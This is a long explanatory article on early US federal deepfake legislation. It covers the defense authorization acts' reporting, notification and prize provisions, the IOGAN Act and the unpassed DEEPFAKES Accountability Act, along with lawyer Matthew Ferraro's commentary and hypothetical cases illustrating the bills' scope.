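# Matthew F. Ferraro on federal deepfake law: the defense authorization acts, the IOGAN Act and the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act

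## Ferraro and the first deepfake bills in Congress, 2019

A deepfake is a realistic video, audio recording, image or text made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show something that did not happen. The United States Congress began to address deepfakes seriously in 2019. The laws it passed over the next two years ordered federal agencies to study them and report back. A bill that would have required creators to label their deepfakes did not get past committee.

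Matthew F. Ferraro, an American lawyer, has written about these measures since 2019. He was a US government intelligence officer before he joined the law firm WilmerHale, according to the firm. He was a senior associate there in 2019 and counsel by 2021, when his author's note in Ferraro and Tompros's *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground* (2021) listed his fields as national security, cybersecurity and crisis management. He has also been a visiting fellow and then a senior fellow of the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University. He worked at the Department of Homeland Security from 2023 to 2025 and then moved to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Much of his early writing concerns how false media can damage companies, which Congress, with an election coming, discussed less.

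Many early deepfakes were made with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Feeney (2021), in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve*, describes its two parts, a generator and a discriminator, which train each other. The generator produces a fake, such as a face, and the discriminator tries to distinguish it from genuine pictures. When the discriminator catches a fake, the generator adjusts to make the next one harder to catch. When the discriminator misses one, it adjusts instead. After enough rounds, the fakes can fool people too. This makes it harder to rely on detection software to solve the problem, because forgers can use a better detector to train a better generator. Nextgov's *Deepfakes are coming and lawmakers are looking for answers* (2019) similarly reported that detection tools often rely on the technology that forgers use to refine their work.

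A video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, drew millions of views in May 2019 and set off the debate in Washington. Somebody had slowed down ordinary footage so that she seemed to slur her words, a kind of fake known in the field as a "cheapfake" rather than a deepfake. Facebook labelled the video but declined to remove it. Ferraro wrote about the clip for CNN that June, in an article excerpted in LawFuel's *6 Ways Businesses Can Battle Disinformation*, and treated it as a rudimentary example of what AI would soon do better.

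On June 13 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which the Office of Congressman Himes (2019) called the first of its kind. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, wanted social media companies to have policies in place before the 2020 election. Clint Watts, a researcher on foreign influence campaigns, said China and Russia would use deepfakes against dissidents at home and audiences in the West. Nextgov quoted Danielle Citron, a law professor, on a practical difficulty: "You have to be able to find the defendant to still prosecute them". Several witnesses said American law has long protected altered footage made as comedy or political satire.

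Some of that summer's bills contained a reporting requirement, which orders an agency to study a matter and report to Congress but does not regulate private conduct. Others would have regulated people who make or spread deepfakes. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020) listed four federal bills, three of which only ordered studies: the Deepfake Report Act, the IOGAN Act (on research into manipulated media) and a bill by Senator Ben Sasse on the online exploitation of service members. The fourth was the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act.

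### The Deepfake Report Act

Four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Deepfakes Report Act of 2019* (2019) on June 28, 2019. A bipartisan group of senators led by Rob Portman filed the same provisions on July 9 as the *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). The House bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to produce a first report within 200 days of enactment and another every 18 months, although its long title described an annual one.

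The bill calls a deepfake a "digital content forgery" and defines it as using emerging technologies, such as AI and machine learning, to fake or alter sound, pictures or text in order to mislead people. The definition requires both an intent to mislead and "emerging" technology, and the slowed-down Pelosi video probably fails the second requirement.

The department would have had to answer three groups of questions. The first covered the technology and its use: how the tools work and are changing, how foreign and domestic sources use them in cyberattacks, pornography and the media, how foreign governments could use them against national security, how private American organizations could use them, and what benefits they might bring. The second covered methods for telling forged content from genuine and the available countermeasures. The third was whether the government needed new legal powers.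 For each report, the department would have had to consult the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Justice Department's computer crime section, the White House science office, two federal science agencies, the Federal Election Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It would also have had to hear from interested parties, through public hearings or otherwise.

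In July, WilmerHale sent its clients an alert on the bill, *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of “Deepfake” Videos*. The subject is close to Ferraro's own, but his authorship is unconfirmed, so it is safer to attribute the alert to the firm. WilmerHale highlighted three features of the bill.

The definition covers text as well as sound and pictures. It is wider than the one in the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, which would not cover a forged memo in an executive's name.

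The bill's definition has no exception for parody or satire, although civil liberties groups feared that attempts to regulate harmful videos would cover both. The omission could not hurt anyone because the bill only ordered reports, and most open parody lacks an intent to mislead. It would matter more if Congress reused the definition in a law with penalties.

The FTC is on the list of agencies. The firm thought this noteworthy because the FTC protects consumers and competition, and disinformation had already harmed businesses through false stories about brands and manipulated share prices.

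The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs changed that last feature on July 24, when it adopted a substitute text, according to its report on the *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). The new text called for annual reports for five years and narrowed parts of the study to deepfakes used to commit fraud, cause harm or violate civil rights. It also made consultation optional, so the department could leave out the FTC. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at under $500,000 over about five years, and the committee found that the bill would have no regulatory impact. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on October 24, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). It then sat in the House until Congress included a version in the defense act for fiscal year 2021.

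### The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act

Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from Brooklyn, introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act (H.R. 3230) on June 12, 2019, the day before the hearing. Its name stands for "Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances by Keeping Exploitation Subject to Accountability". In *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos*, Frost (2019) described the bill as a response to fears about the 2020 election. The Daily Journal (2020) called it more comprehensive than the defense authorization act of December 2019, which required only reporting.

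Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2021 on the same plan, and the full scheme is clearest in that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances by Keeping Exploitation Subject* (2021). The duty to label falls on anyone who produces an "advanced technological false personation record" and intends or expects it to go out over the internet. A deepfake of a living person meets that description if

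- it appears to show speech or conduct that never took place, and its maker relied mainly on technical means and not on a human impersonator;
- a reasonable person, considering its quality and where it appears, would believe it;
- the faked speech or conduct harms someone or tends to, for instance through embarrassment, financial loss or a distorted election; and
- the person shown did not consent.

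Deepfakes of the dead count only if they are likely to further a crime or to interfere improperly with an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election.

The required labels depend on the medium. Anything with moving pictures needs a digital watermark embedded in the file. A video with sound also needs at least one spoken statement that it has been altered and a line of text at the bottom of the picture throughout. Both must briefly describe the alteration. Silent images need the line of text but no spoken statement. An audio recording needs a spoken statement at the start and, if it runs past two minutes, another in every two-minute stretch.

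Six exemptions would remove the requirement for spoken and written statements. Five cover more prominent alternative labels, work still in production, recordings of real people without substantial digital changes, edits of older films and music whose performers consented to appear, and government work for public safety or national security. The sixth covers parody, historical re-enactment and fiction, where the context would keep a reasonable person from taking the fake as real. The watermark would still be required unless the Attorney General exempted a whole class of material. A producer in doubt could ask the Attorney General for an advisory opinion and get an answer within 30 days.

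Press accounts tended to say that leaving off the label would be a crime. The text is narrower than that. Prison, for up to five years, is possible only if the maker knowingly omits the label and one of four further conditions holds:

- the deepfake is sexual and the maker means to humiliate or harass the person shown;
- the maker means to cause violence or conflict or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the deepfake poses a credible threat of doing so;
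- the maker is committing fraud, false personation or identity theft;
- the maker is a foreign power or its agent and means to influence an American policy debate or election.

The civil penalty has no such conditions and can reach $150,000 per record for any violation. The same penalties apply to people who remove the labels from someone else's deepfake to distribute it.

Victims could also sue. They would receive the greater of a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the maker's profits. The fixed sum would be $50,000 where there was harm or a tangible risk of it, $100,000 if the deepfake showed outrageous conduct, and $150,000 if it was explicit and meant to humiliate. Victims who feared more publicity could ask to file under seal. Federal jurisdiction would extend abroad if the defendant or the person shown was a US citizen or permanent resident.

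In a hypothetical case, a 90-second video shows the head of an Ohio bank telling colleagues that the bank cannot cover Friday's withdrawals. She is a US citizen, she never said this, and nobody asked her permission to make the video.

Suppose first that a business school lecturer made the video for a course on crisis management and put it online. Despite her good motives, she has to label it, because viewers would believe the clip and it could start a run on the bank. She complies with the bill by embedding a watermark, adding a spoken notice and running a line of text along the bottom. The banker could still sue her for defamation, because the labels are no defence under other laws. If she forgets the labels, she does not risk prison, since none of the four conditions applies, but she does risk the civil penalty. The banker could also claim at least $50,000 if the clip harmed the banker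 or came close to doing so. The lecturer might fairly reply that nobody who saw the clip on a course page would take it as real, but this would no longer hold if someone copied it to a site without that context.

Suppose that an unknown person abroad posted the same clip without labels after betting against the bank's shares. This is a crime under the bill because it is part of a securities fraud, and American jurisdiction applies because the banker is a citizen. But unless the maker is found, prosecutors cannot make an arrest and the banker cannot sue the maker personally. The bill would let her file an action *in rem*, a lawsuit against the video itself, in her home district after a diligent search for its maker. The court could only declare that the clip is probably false and lacks the required labels, and order the maker to forfeit any profits. No website would have to take the clip down,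 and the order would come long after Friday, but she could show it to depositors and newspapers.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected that the bill threatened free speech and would not work. Malwarebytes reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained of severe penalties for acts the bill did not fully define, and gave the intent to "humiliate" as an example. At least in the 2021 text, that intent supports a criminal charge only when the deepfake is sexual, which is a narrower use than the complaint suggests.

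Feeney argued that satirists would have to label lawful work and that the labels would spoil the realism it depends on. The parody exemption resolves much of this problem, but it does not help satirists whose joke is to fool people for a minute. They would have to ask the Attorney General for a waiver and show that compliance would impede protected speech, which is an odd safeguard for political satire because it makes satirists apply to the government.

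The futility objection seems harder to answer. Feeney pointed out that watermarks are easy to remove, even automatically, and that people determined to interfere in an election would evade the rule. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, supported the bill but agreed that it was unlikely to stop malicious deepfakes. He argued that honest makers would know what the law allowed, victims would have a remedy in the rare cases where somebody identified the culprit, and Congress would have a foundation to build on. Clarke defended the bill to ABC News in 2023, saying it would "establish a baseline so we can discern who is intending to harm us".

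The invented bank video supports Lipkowitz's point, since the bill affects the lecturer far more than the fraudster. Clarke's baseline also has a gap. Genuine footage carries no label under the bill, and neither does a malicious fake, so a viewer can't tell from a missing label whether a clip is real. If honest fakes always carried labels, the dishonest ones might even become more believable.

Adam Dodge, who founded a nonprofit against technology-enabled abuse, told Malwarebytes that labels do nothing for victims of deepfake pornography because "the people watching those videos don't care that they're fake". He put such pornography at 96 percent of all deepfakes online. The bill offers these victims damages and sealed filings, but the only injunction it spells out is an order to comply with the labelling rules that Dodge considered useless to them.

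Lipkowitz wanted the bill to cover deepfakes made in the course of any crime or civil wrong, as Sasse's 2018 bill would have done. He also thought it missed domestic actors who spread false depictions of politicians. That is only partly right under the 2021 wording, because the condition about interfering with an election applies to anyone, and only the clause on influencing policy debates is limited to foreign powers.

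### The later versions

H.R. 3230 had 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and its last recorded action was a referral to a House subcommittee on June 28, 2019, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019). BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) shows that the 2021 version died when its Congress ended in January 2023.

Clarke introduced a new version of the bill in September 2023, this time with one co-sponsor, Glenn Ivey of Maryland. Her office presented it as an update for advances in detection and provenance technology (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2023). Provenance tools attach tamper-evident data to a file to show where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. The 2023 *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* replaces the watermark with this provenance technology (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

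The larger change concerned online platforms. In 2019 Clarke's office told reporters that the labelling duty would fall on the individual maker, not on social media companies. The 2023 bill would have required platforms to run a system for detecting deepfakes and to have the technical capability to add provenance data and labels to them, with the FTC as enforcer. This would help the Ohio banker somewhat, because a platform might detect the clip, but the bill did not require platforms to remove anything.

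The 2023 bill also went to committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No successor seems to have followed in the 2025–26 Congress, so the labelling duty that Clarke first proposed in 2019 has never become law.

### What Ferraro said in 2019

In September 2019, Ferraro wrote WilmerHale's *Deepfake Legislation*, a survey of every pending and adopted deepfake law in the country. NSI's *Matthew F. Ferraro In The News* lists him as its author. That November he spoke about the same laws on a panel in Washington, according to WilmerHale's *Fix Fake Symposium on Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2019). Clarke's bill, H.R. 3230, is also among the materials for his interview on a legal podcast, National Security Law Today's *Disinformation and Deepfakes with Matthew Ferraro*. The firm's summary of the survey and the podcast's notes describe or list legislation without judging it, so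 they don't show what Ferraro thought of the bill.

Ferraro's recorded opinions from these months are about the states, which were moving faster than Congress. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual pornography to deepfakes in July 2019. In September, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video in the last 30 days before an election if the aim is to hurt a candidate or change the result. Ferraro used the Texas law as his lead example in WilmerHale's *Texas Law Could Signal More State, Federal Deepfake Bans*. California followed in October with one law on pornography and another on elections.

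Ferraro was relaxed about the variety. He told Malwarebytes in January 2020 that it was an example of "the laboratories of democracy", the idea that states can try out policies for the rest of the country. He was more doubtful about laws against cheapfakes. He expected lawmakers to struggle to draft a bill that covered them all, because a definition that broad could also cover ordinary video editing. For example, a broadcaster who cuts from a candidate's speech to the faces in the audience changes the impression the speech leaves, without any malice.

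He did not apply this to Clarke's bill, but one easily could. Her definition refers to "technical means" and does not include AI as a requirement, so it could arguably cover the slowed-down Pelosi video, which the Deepfake Report Act probably does not. The bill would then depend on its other tests, especially the harm test and the exemption for footage without substantial digital changes, to exclude ordinary editing.

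## The first federal deepfake law: the FY2020 defense act

On December 20, 2019, while that summer's bills were still waiting in Congress, President Trump signed the first federal law on deepfakes as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2020. A WilmerHale alert three days later described a $738 billion bill that had passed the Senate 86 to 8 and the House 377 to 48. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set US defense policy, so members often attach provisions that might fail on their own. The 2020 act ran to more than a thousand pages, and two of its sections, 5709 and 5724, dealt with deepfakes.

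Both sections belong to an intelligence authorization act that Congress included in the NDAA. The House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated that act, according to the Congressional Record (2019). That origin helps explain why the deepfake duties fall on the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the US intelligence community, and why they mostly concern foreign governments. The House's intelligence bill listed a deepfakes prize when it was introduced, according to the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor. The reporting section may have come from Stephanie Murphy, a Florida congresswoman. Her proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22*, has the same heading and opening words as section 5709.

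### The report on foreign deepfakes

Section 5709 calls deepfakes "machine-manipulated media" and takes its definition from section 5724. Howard and Shapiro (2020) wrote in *Dealing with deepfakes*, published in the Daily Journal, that the act left the term undefined, probably because they missed the cross-reference. The term covers video, images and audio generated or substantially modified with machine learning in order to falsely depict events, falsely depict a person's speech or conduct, or depict people who do not exist. The last category is useful because it covers the invented faces that fake social media accounts use as profile pictures. The act separately defines "machine-generated text" as text produced with machine learning to resemble natural writing.

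The definition excludes cheapfakes, such as the slowed-down Pelosi video. That video involved no machine learning, so the section would not cover it even if a foreign government had made it.

The DNI had 180 days, until June 17, 2020, to report to the congressional intelligence committees on the threat deepfakes posed to national security and on how foreign governments used or might use them. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* details the required contents.

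The report had to begin by assessing the technical capabilities of foreign governments, their affiliates and foreign individuals. It had to assess separately how well China and Russia could each produce and detect deepfakes. An annex had to name the government bodies in both countries known to have supported deepfake research, development or distribution. It also had to name companies, universities and other organizations that had played a meaningful part, including through "civil-military fusion", the pooling of civilian and military technology.

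The DNI then had to assess how foreign actors were using, or could use, deepfakes and machine-generated text against American interests. The statute lists these uses: spreading misinformation, discrediting political opponents or "disfavored populations", and running intelligence or influence operations. Those operations could target the United States, its allies or other places believed to face Chinese or Russian interference. WilmerHale thought Ukraine would probably be one of those places.

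The DNI also had to identify tools for deterring, detecting and attributing foreign deepfakes, built by the government or by private companies with its support, and to analyse their drawbacks, including any risk to privacy.

The remaining questions were about the intelligence agencies themselves: which offices led the work on deepfakes and which should, how quickly and confidently the agencies could tell whether a recording was fake, and what would happen as fakes became better and more numerous. These may be the most useful questions in the section, because the answers would show whether the agencies could help in an emergency. If analysts need three days to authenticate a clip, for example, they can't do much about one that appears the night before a vote.

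The DNI also had to recommend whether the intelligence community needed more legal authority, money or specialists. The section did not require the DNI to advise on whether Congress should regulate the people who make deepfakes or the platforms that carry them, or give victims a way to sue.

The report had to be unclassified, although the DNI could add a classified annex. The section does not require anyone to publish it. The 2019 text also required the DNI to send the committees any significant updates every year (U.S. Code, 2019). Congress repealed that duty in December 2022, which left a single report and a separate duty to notify.

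### When the DNI must notify Congress

The duty to notify has no end date. The DNI must tell the congressional intelligence committees each time he or she determines that two conditions hold:

- there is credible information that a foreign entity has tried, is trying or will try to deploy a deepfake or machine-generated text aimed at American elections or domestic political processes; and
- the campaign can be attributed to a foreign government, an entity affiliated with one, or a foreign individual.

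WilmerHale described the notification requirement as two duties, one to notify Congress of the foreign activity and another to notify it if attribution was possible. The statute joins the two conditions with "and", so both must be met before any notice is due. The Director of National Intelligence may therefore wait until analysts know who is behind a suspicious campaign, whereas on the firm's reading Congress would hear about it while they were still working that out. The second condition does not require proof of government involvement, because attribution to a foreign individual is enough.

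Suppose an audio clip appears ten days before a close Senate election, and in it one candidate seems to promise donors that she will vote to close the state's largest Army base. She never said it; somebody cloned her voice with machine learning.

If a contractor for Russian military intelligence made the clip, and American agencies have intercepted his messages about it, the DNI must notify the committees, because the clip is a deepfake aimed at an election and the agencies can attribute it. If the messages show that he plans to release it next week, the notice is due before anybody has heard it. The duty applies whether or not any voters believe the clip.

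If a student in the candidate's own state made the clip as a hoax, the DNI does not have to notify anyone, even though voters hear the same words. The case is harder if Russian accounts find and spread the student's clip. A notice is arguably due then, because the duty depends on who deploys a deepfake and the statute does not mention who made it.

Now suppose that criminals abroad use the same software to imitate the head of a company that supplies the base. They telephone the company's bookkeeper, who wires them $240,000. The crime is serious, but the DNI need not notify Congress, even if the criminals work for a foreign government, because the deepfake targets the company's money and not an election or a political process.

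Any required notice goes only to the intelligence committees. The section doesn't require the DNI to warn the candidate, the voters or the platforms carrying the clip, and it sets no fixed deadline for notifying the committees. The candidate might therefore lose the election before learning that the government knew who made the recording.

### The detection prize

Section 5724 requires the DNI to hold a prize competition for technology that detects deepfakes automatically. It assigns the competition to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Prizes can reward research, development or commercialization, so a company with a nearly finished product could compete against a university laboratory.

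The statute, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, limits prizes for the deepfake detection competition to $5 million in total, however many winners there are. The section sets no minimum award and no deadline for holding the competition. WilmerHale also described the $5 million as a total, but Malwarebytes' *Rules on deepfakes take hold in the US* (2020) gave it as a yearly limit. C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019) reported up to $5 million in cash prizes without mentioning a yearly limit.

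This was a modest sum even in 2019. Howard and Shapiro noted that Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and others were already sponsoring a detection challenge backed by $10 million in grants. The federal prize was also narrower than the reporting requirement in section 5709, which required the DNI to study machine-written text. The definition of machine-manipulated media excludes text, so a program that detected machine-written news articles could not win.

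The section also does not specify whether a winning detector's methods should be published, which leaves that choice to the people running the competition. Publishing the methods might help forgers improve their fakes, but keeping them secret would make the tool less useful to newspapers and companies.

### How Ferraro and others received the law

Ferraro told Malwarebytes in January 2020 that the act was "the first federal legislation on deepfakes in the history of the world". He said the response to manipulated media filled him with "some sense of hope and satisfaction", despite complaints that legislatures are slow and that special interests have captured Congress. He thought the speed of both chambers "should be a moment of pride".

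Congress moved quickly, and Trump signed the act about six months after the House Intelligence Committee's first hearing on deepfakes. By then the Senate had also passed the Deepfake Report Act, and the House had passed the IOGAN Act. But none of the three measures restricted what anyone could make or post, and lawmakers can agree on a study much more easily than on a new crime. Clarke's bill, which did carry penalties, was still in committee.

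Lee Tien, a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was also pleased, for almost the opposite reason. His organization had warned Congress that summer not to rush into regulating deepfakes. Tien told Malwarebytes that he saw little political significance in the act, since Congress had used the NDAA to order reports for years, but that it might give people a common body of knowledge from which to make policy. He hoped that most of the DNI's report would be public, so that outsiders could learn what foreign governments were doing and what American agencies were funding. He cautioned that the findings would not necessarily lead Congress to act.

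Tien's view fits the act's text better than Ferraro's enthusiasm does, although the two men disagreed less than their tones suggest. Ferraro praised Congress for noticing the problem early, but he did not tell Malwarebytes that the act had solved it. Howard and Shapiro were less patient than either man and thought a federal law with effective enforcement and real remedies for victims was still a long way off.

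In July 2020, Ferraro, Chipman and Preston published a journal version of the alert, *The Federal "Deepfakes" Law*, which covered the same three measures: the report, the notices to Congress and the prize. WilmerHale's summary of the article calls the measures "important policy innovations", especially in view of the coming election.

### Companies as targets

The act gave businesses very little. They could compete for the prize, and some might receive government support for detection tools, but no agency had to warn a company that a foreign government was targeting it with deepfakes.

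In March 2020, Ferraro and Golson (2020) argued in *The Next Gray Zone Conflict* that states would increasingly target American companies with disinformation. They used "gray zone" to mean hostile acts between diplomacy and war. Preston Golson was a former CIA analyst and spokesman who had moved to the Brunswick Group.

Their argument rests mainly on incentives. They cited an Oxford University count of more than 70 countries with state disinformation units, and such campaigns are cheap to run and easy to deny. A campaign against a foreign company can also help a competitor at home. Russia had spread false stories about American fracking, which threatens its oil income. Its television channel RT America had linked 5G mobile signals to cancer and autism when Russia had no comparable technology. A well-known brand can represent its country, so an attack on the brand may serve as an attack on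 the country.

They thought deepfakes would make this worse. They imagined a Chinese carmaker publishing a convincing fake video of an American self-driving car in a gruesome crash. If the Chinese government was involved, the DNI's report under Section 5709 could discuss the video as a threat to American interests. But the video would not trigger a notice to Congress unless it was also aimed at a political process, such as a Senate vote on self-driving cars.

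Their best real example was a 2015 food-poisoning hoax that involved no deepfake. On Thanksgiving Day, someone calling herself Alice Norton wrote on a cooking website that her family had fallen ill after eating a turkey linked to Koch's Family Farm, a small business in Pennsylvania. Thousands of similar posts followed, and one article claimed that 200 people in New York were in critical condition. The farm began a food safety review before it realized the story was false. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a "troll factory" in St. Petersburg, had spread some of the stories.

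The farm's president suspected that the trolls had confused his business with the politically active Koch brothers. John Kelly, a propaganda expert, thought they were practising for the 2016 election. Either way, the case is weak evidence that states deliberately targeted companies, but it shows that an information campaign can hurt a business even if no one meant to harm it. It also shows how much the 2019 act leaves out, since a few false posts typed by people are neither machine-manipulated media nor machine-generated text.

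Ferraro and Golson wanted companies to prepare for disinformation much as they prepare for a data breach, by looking for weak points in their reputations and rehearsing a response. They also wanted government agencies to monitor threats, encourage information sharing, protect consumers and markets, and help companies strengthen their cyber defenses. Among these agencies they named the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

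None of the three has a named role in section 5709. The DNI could learn of a campaign against an American company and tell nobody outside the government without breaching the section. Ferraro and Golson did not discuss the act or propose amending it, but the information sharing they wanted would help close this gap. The duty to notify also depends on attribution, which they said is difficult. If a foreign government hides its part in an election deepfake well enough, Congress may not receive a notice.

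That same month, Ferraro, Stephen Preston and another colleague wrote a client alert, *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*, on what companies could do for themselves. It covered lawsuits against people who create or spread malicious content, under both long-established laws and the new deepfake statutes. The federal act of 2019, however, gave victims no right to sue.

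### Deepfakes as part of a larger problem

By April, Ferraro had come to think that deepfakes alone were too small a subject, because attention to a few striking fakes, such as videos of politicians, gave only a partial view of the problem. In *Through A Straw Darkly*, Ferraro (2020) recalled a conference at New York University the month before, where Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compared a focus on deepfakes to "looking through a straw". Wizner's example was a set of paper fliers about immigrants' rights that somebody had made to look like the ACLU's own and handed out in immigrant communities. Ferraro wrote that the false stories then circulating about the coronavirus had often reminded him of Wizner's remark.

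This criticism also fits the 2019 act, though he did not apply it there. Congress defined the problem by the technology, so the act covers a cloned voice but not a forged flier that might mislead just as many people. That choice is defensible, because a duty to report every foreign falsehood about American politics would overwhelm the intelligence committees with notices, while a duty limited to deepfakes is at least manageable.

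The conference also discussed the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat, described how the Syrian authorities had dismissed incriminating images in this way, which helped to stall intervention in the war. Section 5709 does not require notice of such denials, because a foreign government that falsely called a real recording of an American candidate a deepfake would not have deployed one itself.

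Ferraro saw many options between doing nothing and passing a new law. He thought ethical guidelines, professional rules, agency regulations, informal guidance and even social norms could all discourage malicious uses of deepfakes. As an example, he cited recent House of Representatives ethics guidance that warned against spreading them.

Rules of this kind work best on people with a position to lose. A member of Congress who posts a fake video of an opponent is easy to identify, and colleagues can punish the member without proving a crime. The rules would do little to deter an anonymous contractor in St. Petersburg, who has no such position. Ferraro's proposal would therefore do most about the domestic deepfakes that the 2019 act did not cover, and much less about the foreign ones it was written to track.

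## The FY2021 defense act and the IOGAN Act, December 2020

Congress sent President Trump two more measures on deepfakes in December 2020. Deepfakes had not disrupted the election a month earlier, according to Code and Dagger's *Deepfakes Didn't Disrupt the Presidential Election, But What's Next?* (2020). The defense act for fiscal year 2021 required reports from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. The IOGAN Act directed two federal science agencies to support research on manipulated media. Ferraro reviewed both measures at the end of the month in his article for The Hill, *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes*, and called them "significant yet unheralded early steps".

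On December 23 Trump signed the IOGAN Act but vetoed the defense act for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021) reports that he objected to a plan to rename military bases that honored Confederate leaders, and that he wanted Congress to repeal the liability protections for social media companies in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That repeal would probably have affected websites carrying deepfakes more than the act's own deepfake sections did. The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13, completing the first override of Trump's presidency.

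### The Homeland Security reports

Section 9004 of the defense act is a slightly changed version of the Deepfake Report Act, which had stalled in the House. In June 2020 Rob Portman and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, proposed attaching the bill to the defense act, according to Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law* (2020).

The section requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year of enactment and "annually thereafter for 5 years". Ferraro described this as a yearly report for five years, although the words could also mean a first report and five more. The enacted text, which appears in an online archive of AI laws as ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), says each report must cover

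- the technology behind digital content forgeries, including how it is changing and spreading;
- the types of forgery, including those that people use to commit fraud, to harass, coerce or silence vulnerable groups or individuals, or to violate federal civil rights;
- how foreign governments and their proxies use or could use forgeries to harm national security;
- how non-governmental entities in the United States use or could use them;
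- the dangers and benefits of the technology, including its effect on individuals;
- methods of detection, with recommendations on how to identify suspect content and warn users about it; and
- technical countermeasures.

Most of this comes from the text that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs adopted in 2019, and the definition of a forgery uses the same words. Congress added the harassment, coercion and silencing of vulnerable people to the list of harms. It also required the department to consult the Director of National Intelligence on detection and countermeasures, whereas the 2019 text made all consultation optional.

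The Senate committee had already made a more important cut to Portman's original bill, which required recommendations on whether the government needed additional legal authority. The marked-up bill printed in September 2019 strikes that requirement (U.S. Senate, 2019), and Congress did not restore it in section 9004. The department can still raise the subject, because it may include any information it considers appropriate.

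Ferraro liked the breadth of the study. He told Defense One in June that realistic forgeries could contribute to credential theft, business and insurance fraud, and falsified court evidence. In The Hill, he contrasted the new report with the FY2020 one, which concerned only foreign use of deepfakes against American interests. *U.S. Laws Address Deepfakes*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, also concluded that Congress had expanded the earlier report.

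The text supports them. For example, section 9004 requires Homeland Security to at least describe the type of fraud in the imagined case, where a cloned voice deceives a company's bookkeeper, whoever commits it. This would do little for the bookkeeper, since the department need not investigate or even mention a particular case, and its report might come out a year after the money was gone.

Ferraro also read the words about civil rights as "an apparent reference" to deepfake pornography made without the subject's consent. That reading is plausible, especially alongside the new language on harassment, but the original version of the bill named pornography explicitly and the Senate committee removed the word, which is evidence against it. A report that dealt with pornography in a paragraph would probably comply. Ferraro told Code and Dagger that month that the government had a lot of catching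 up to do on deepfake pornography and child exploitation, though it might be a little ahead of the problem in national security.

Ferraro called the inclusion of text "an important addition". He was concerned that AI-written text could distort conversations on social media and skew the notice-and-comment process, in which a federal agency takes public comments on a proposed rule before it decides. A pesticide maker, for example, could have a language model write 40,000 letters from invented farmers who oppose a new safety limit. No single letter would look suspicious, and an official reading them might well conclude that farmers opposed the rule.

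The FY2020 report already had to cover foreign uses of text, so text was less new than Ferraro's phrase suggests. Section 9004 puts text in the same definition as sound and pictures and extends the study to domestic users such as the pesticide maker. The definition still requires an intent to mislead, so it probably excludes the deepfake that opens Ferraro's article, a satirical video of Trump reading a Christmas story.

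### Deepfakes of service members

The defense act's other deepfake provision, section 589F, gave the Secretary of Defense 150 days, until May 31, 2021, to study the online exploitation of service members and their families, a subject Senator Ben Sasse's earlier bill had also covered. Most of the study concerns deception other than deepfakes. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title V, Section 589F*, the department had to look at predatory loans, unnecessary medical treatments and violent extremist messages aimed at military families, and at how social media algorithms may amplify them. It also had to analyse three known attempts at exploitation and their consequences.

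One item requires an intelligence assessment of the threat from foreign governments and non-state actors who make or use deepfakes featuring service members or their families. The assessment must cover how mature the technology is and how it might be used in information warfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* reports that some analysts feared, for example, that a convincing video of American troops committing war crimes could radicalize viewers or incite violence.

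The section uses the FY2020 act's term, "machine-manipulated media", but defines it more narrowly. The media must falsely depict an individual's speech or conduct, without that person's permission and with malicious intent. A dating profile photo of a soldier who does not exist would count under the FY2020 definition, which includes invented people, but probably not under this one. Neither definition covers text.

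Ferraro thought the provision was notable because of recent reports that a scammer had used deepfakes to impersonate an admiral. The overseas scammer posed on video as the superintendent of the US Naval Academy and began an online romance with a widow in Los Angeles. She sent him at least $287,928, according to The Daily Beast's *Romance Scammer Used Deepfakes to Impersonate a Navy Admiral and Bilk Widow*.

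The case fits the section only in part. The videos were malicious fakes of a serving officer, so they belong in the intelligence assessment. But the widow who lost the money was a civilian, and the section calls for ways to make service members and their families less vulnerable. It does not direct the department to consider people whom a fake officer might deceive. Her loss is closer to the fraud that Homeland Security had to study under section 9004.

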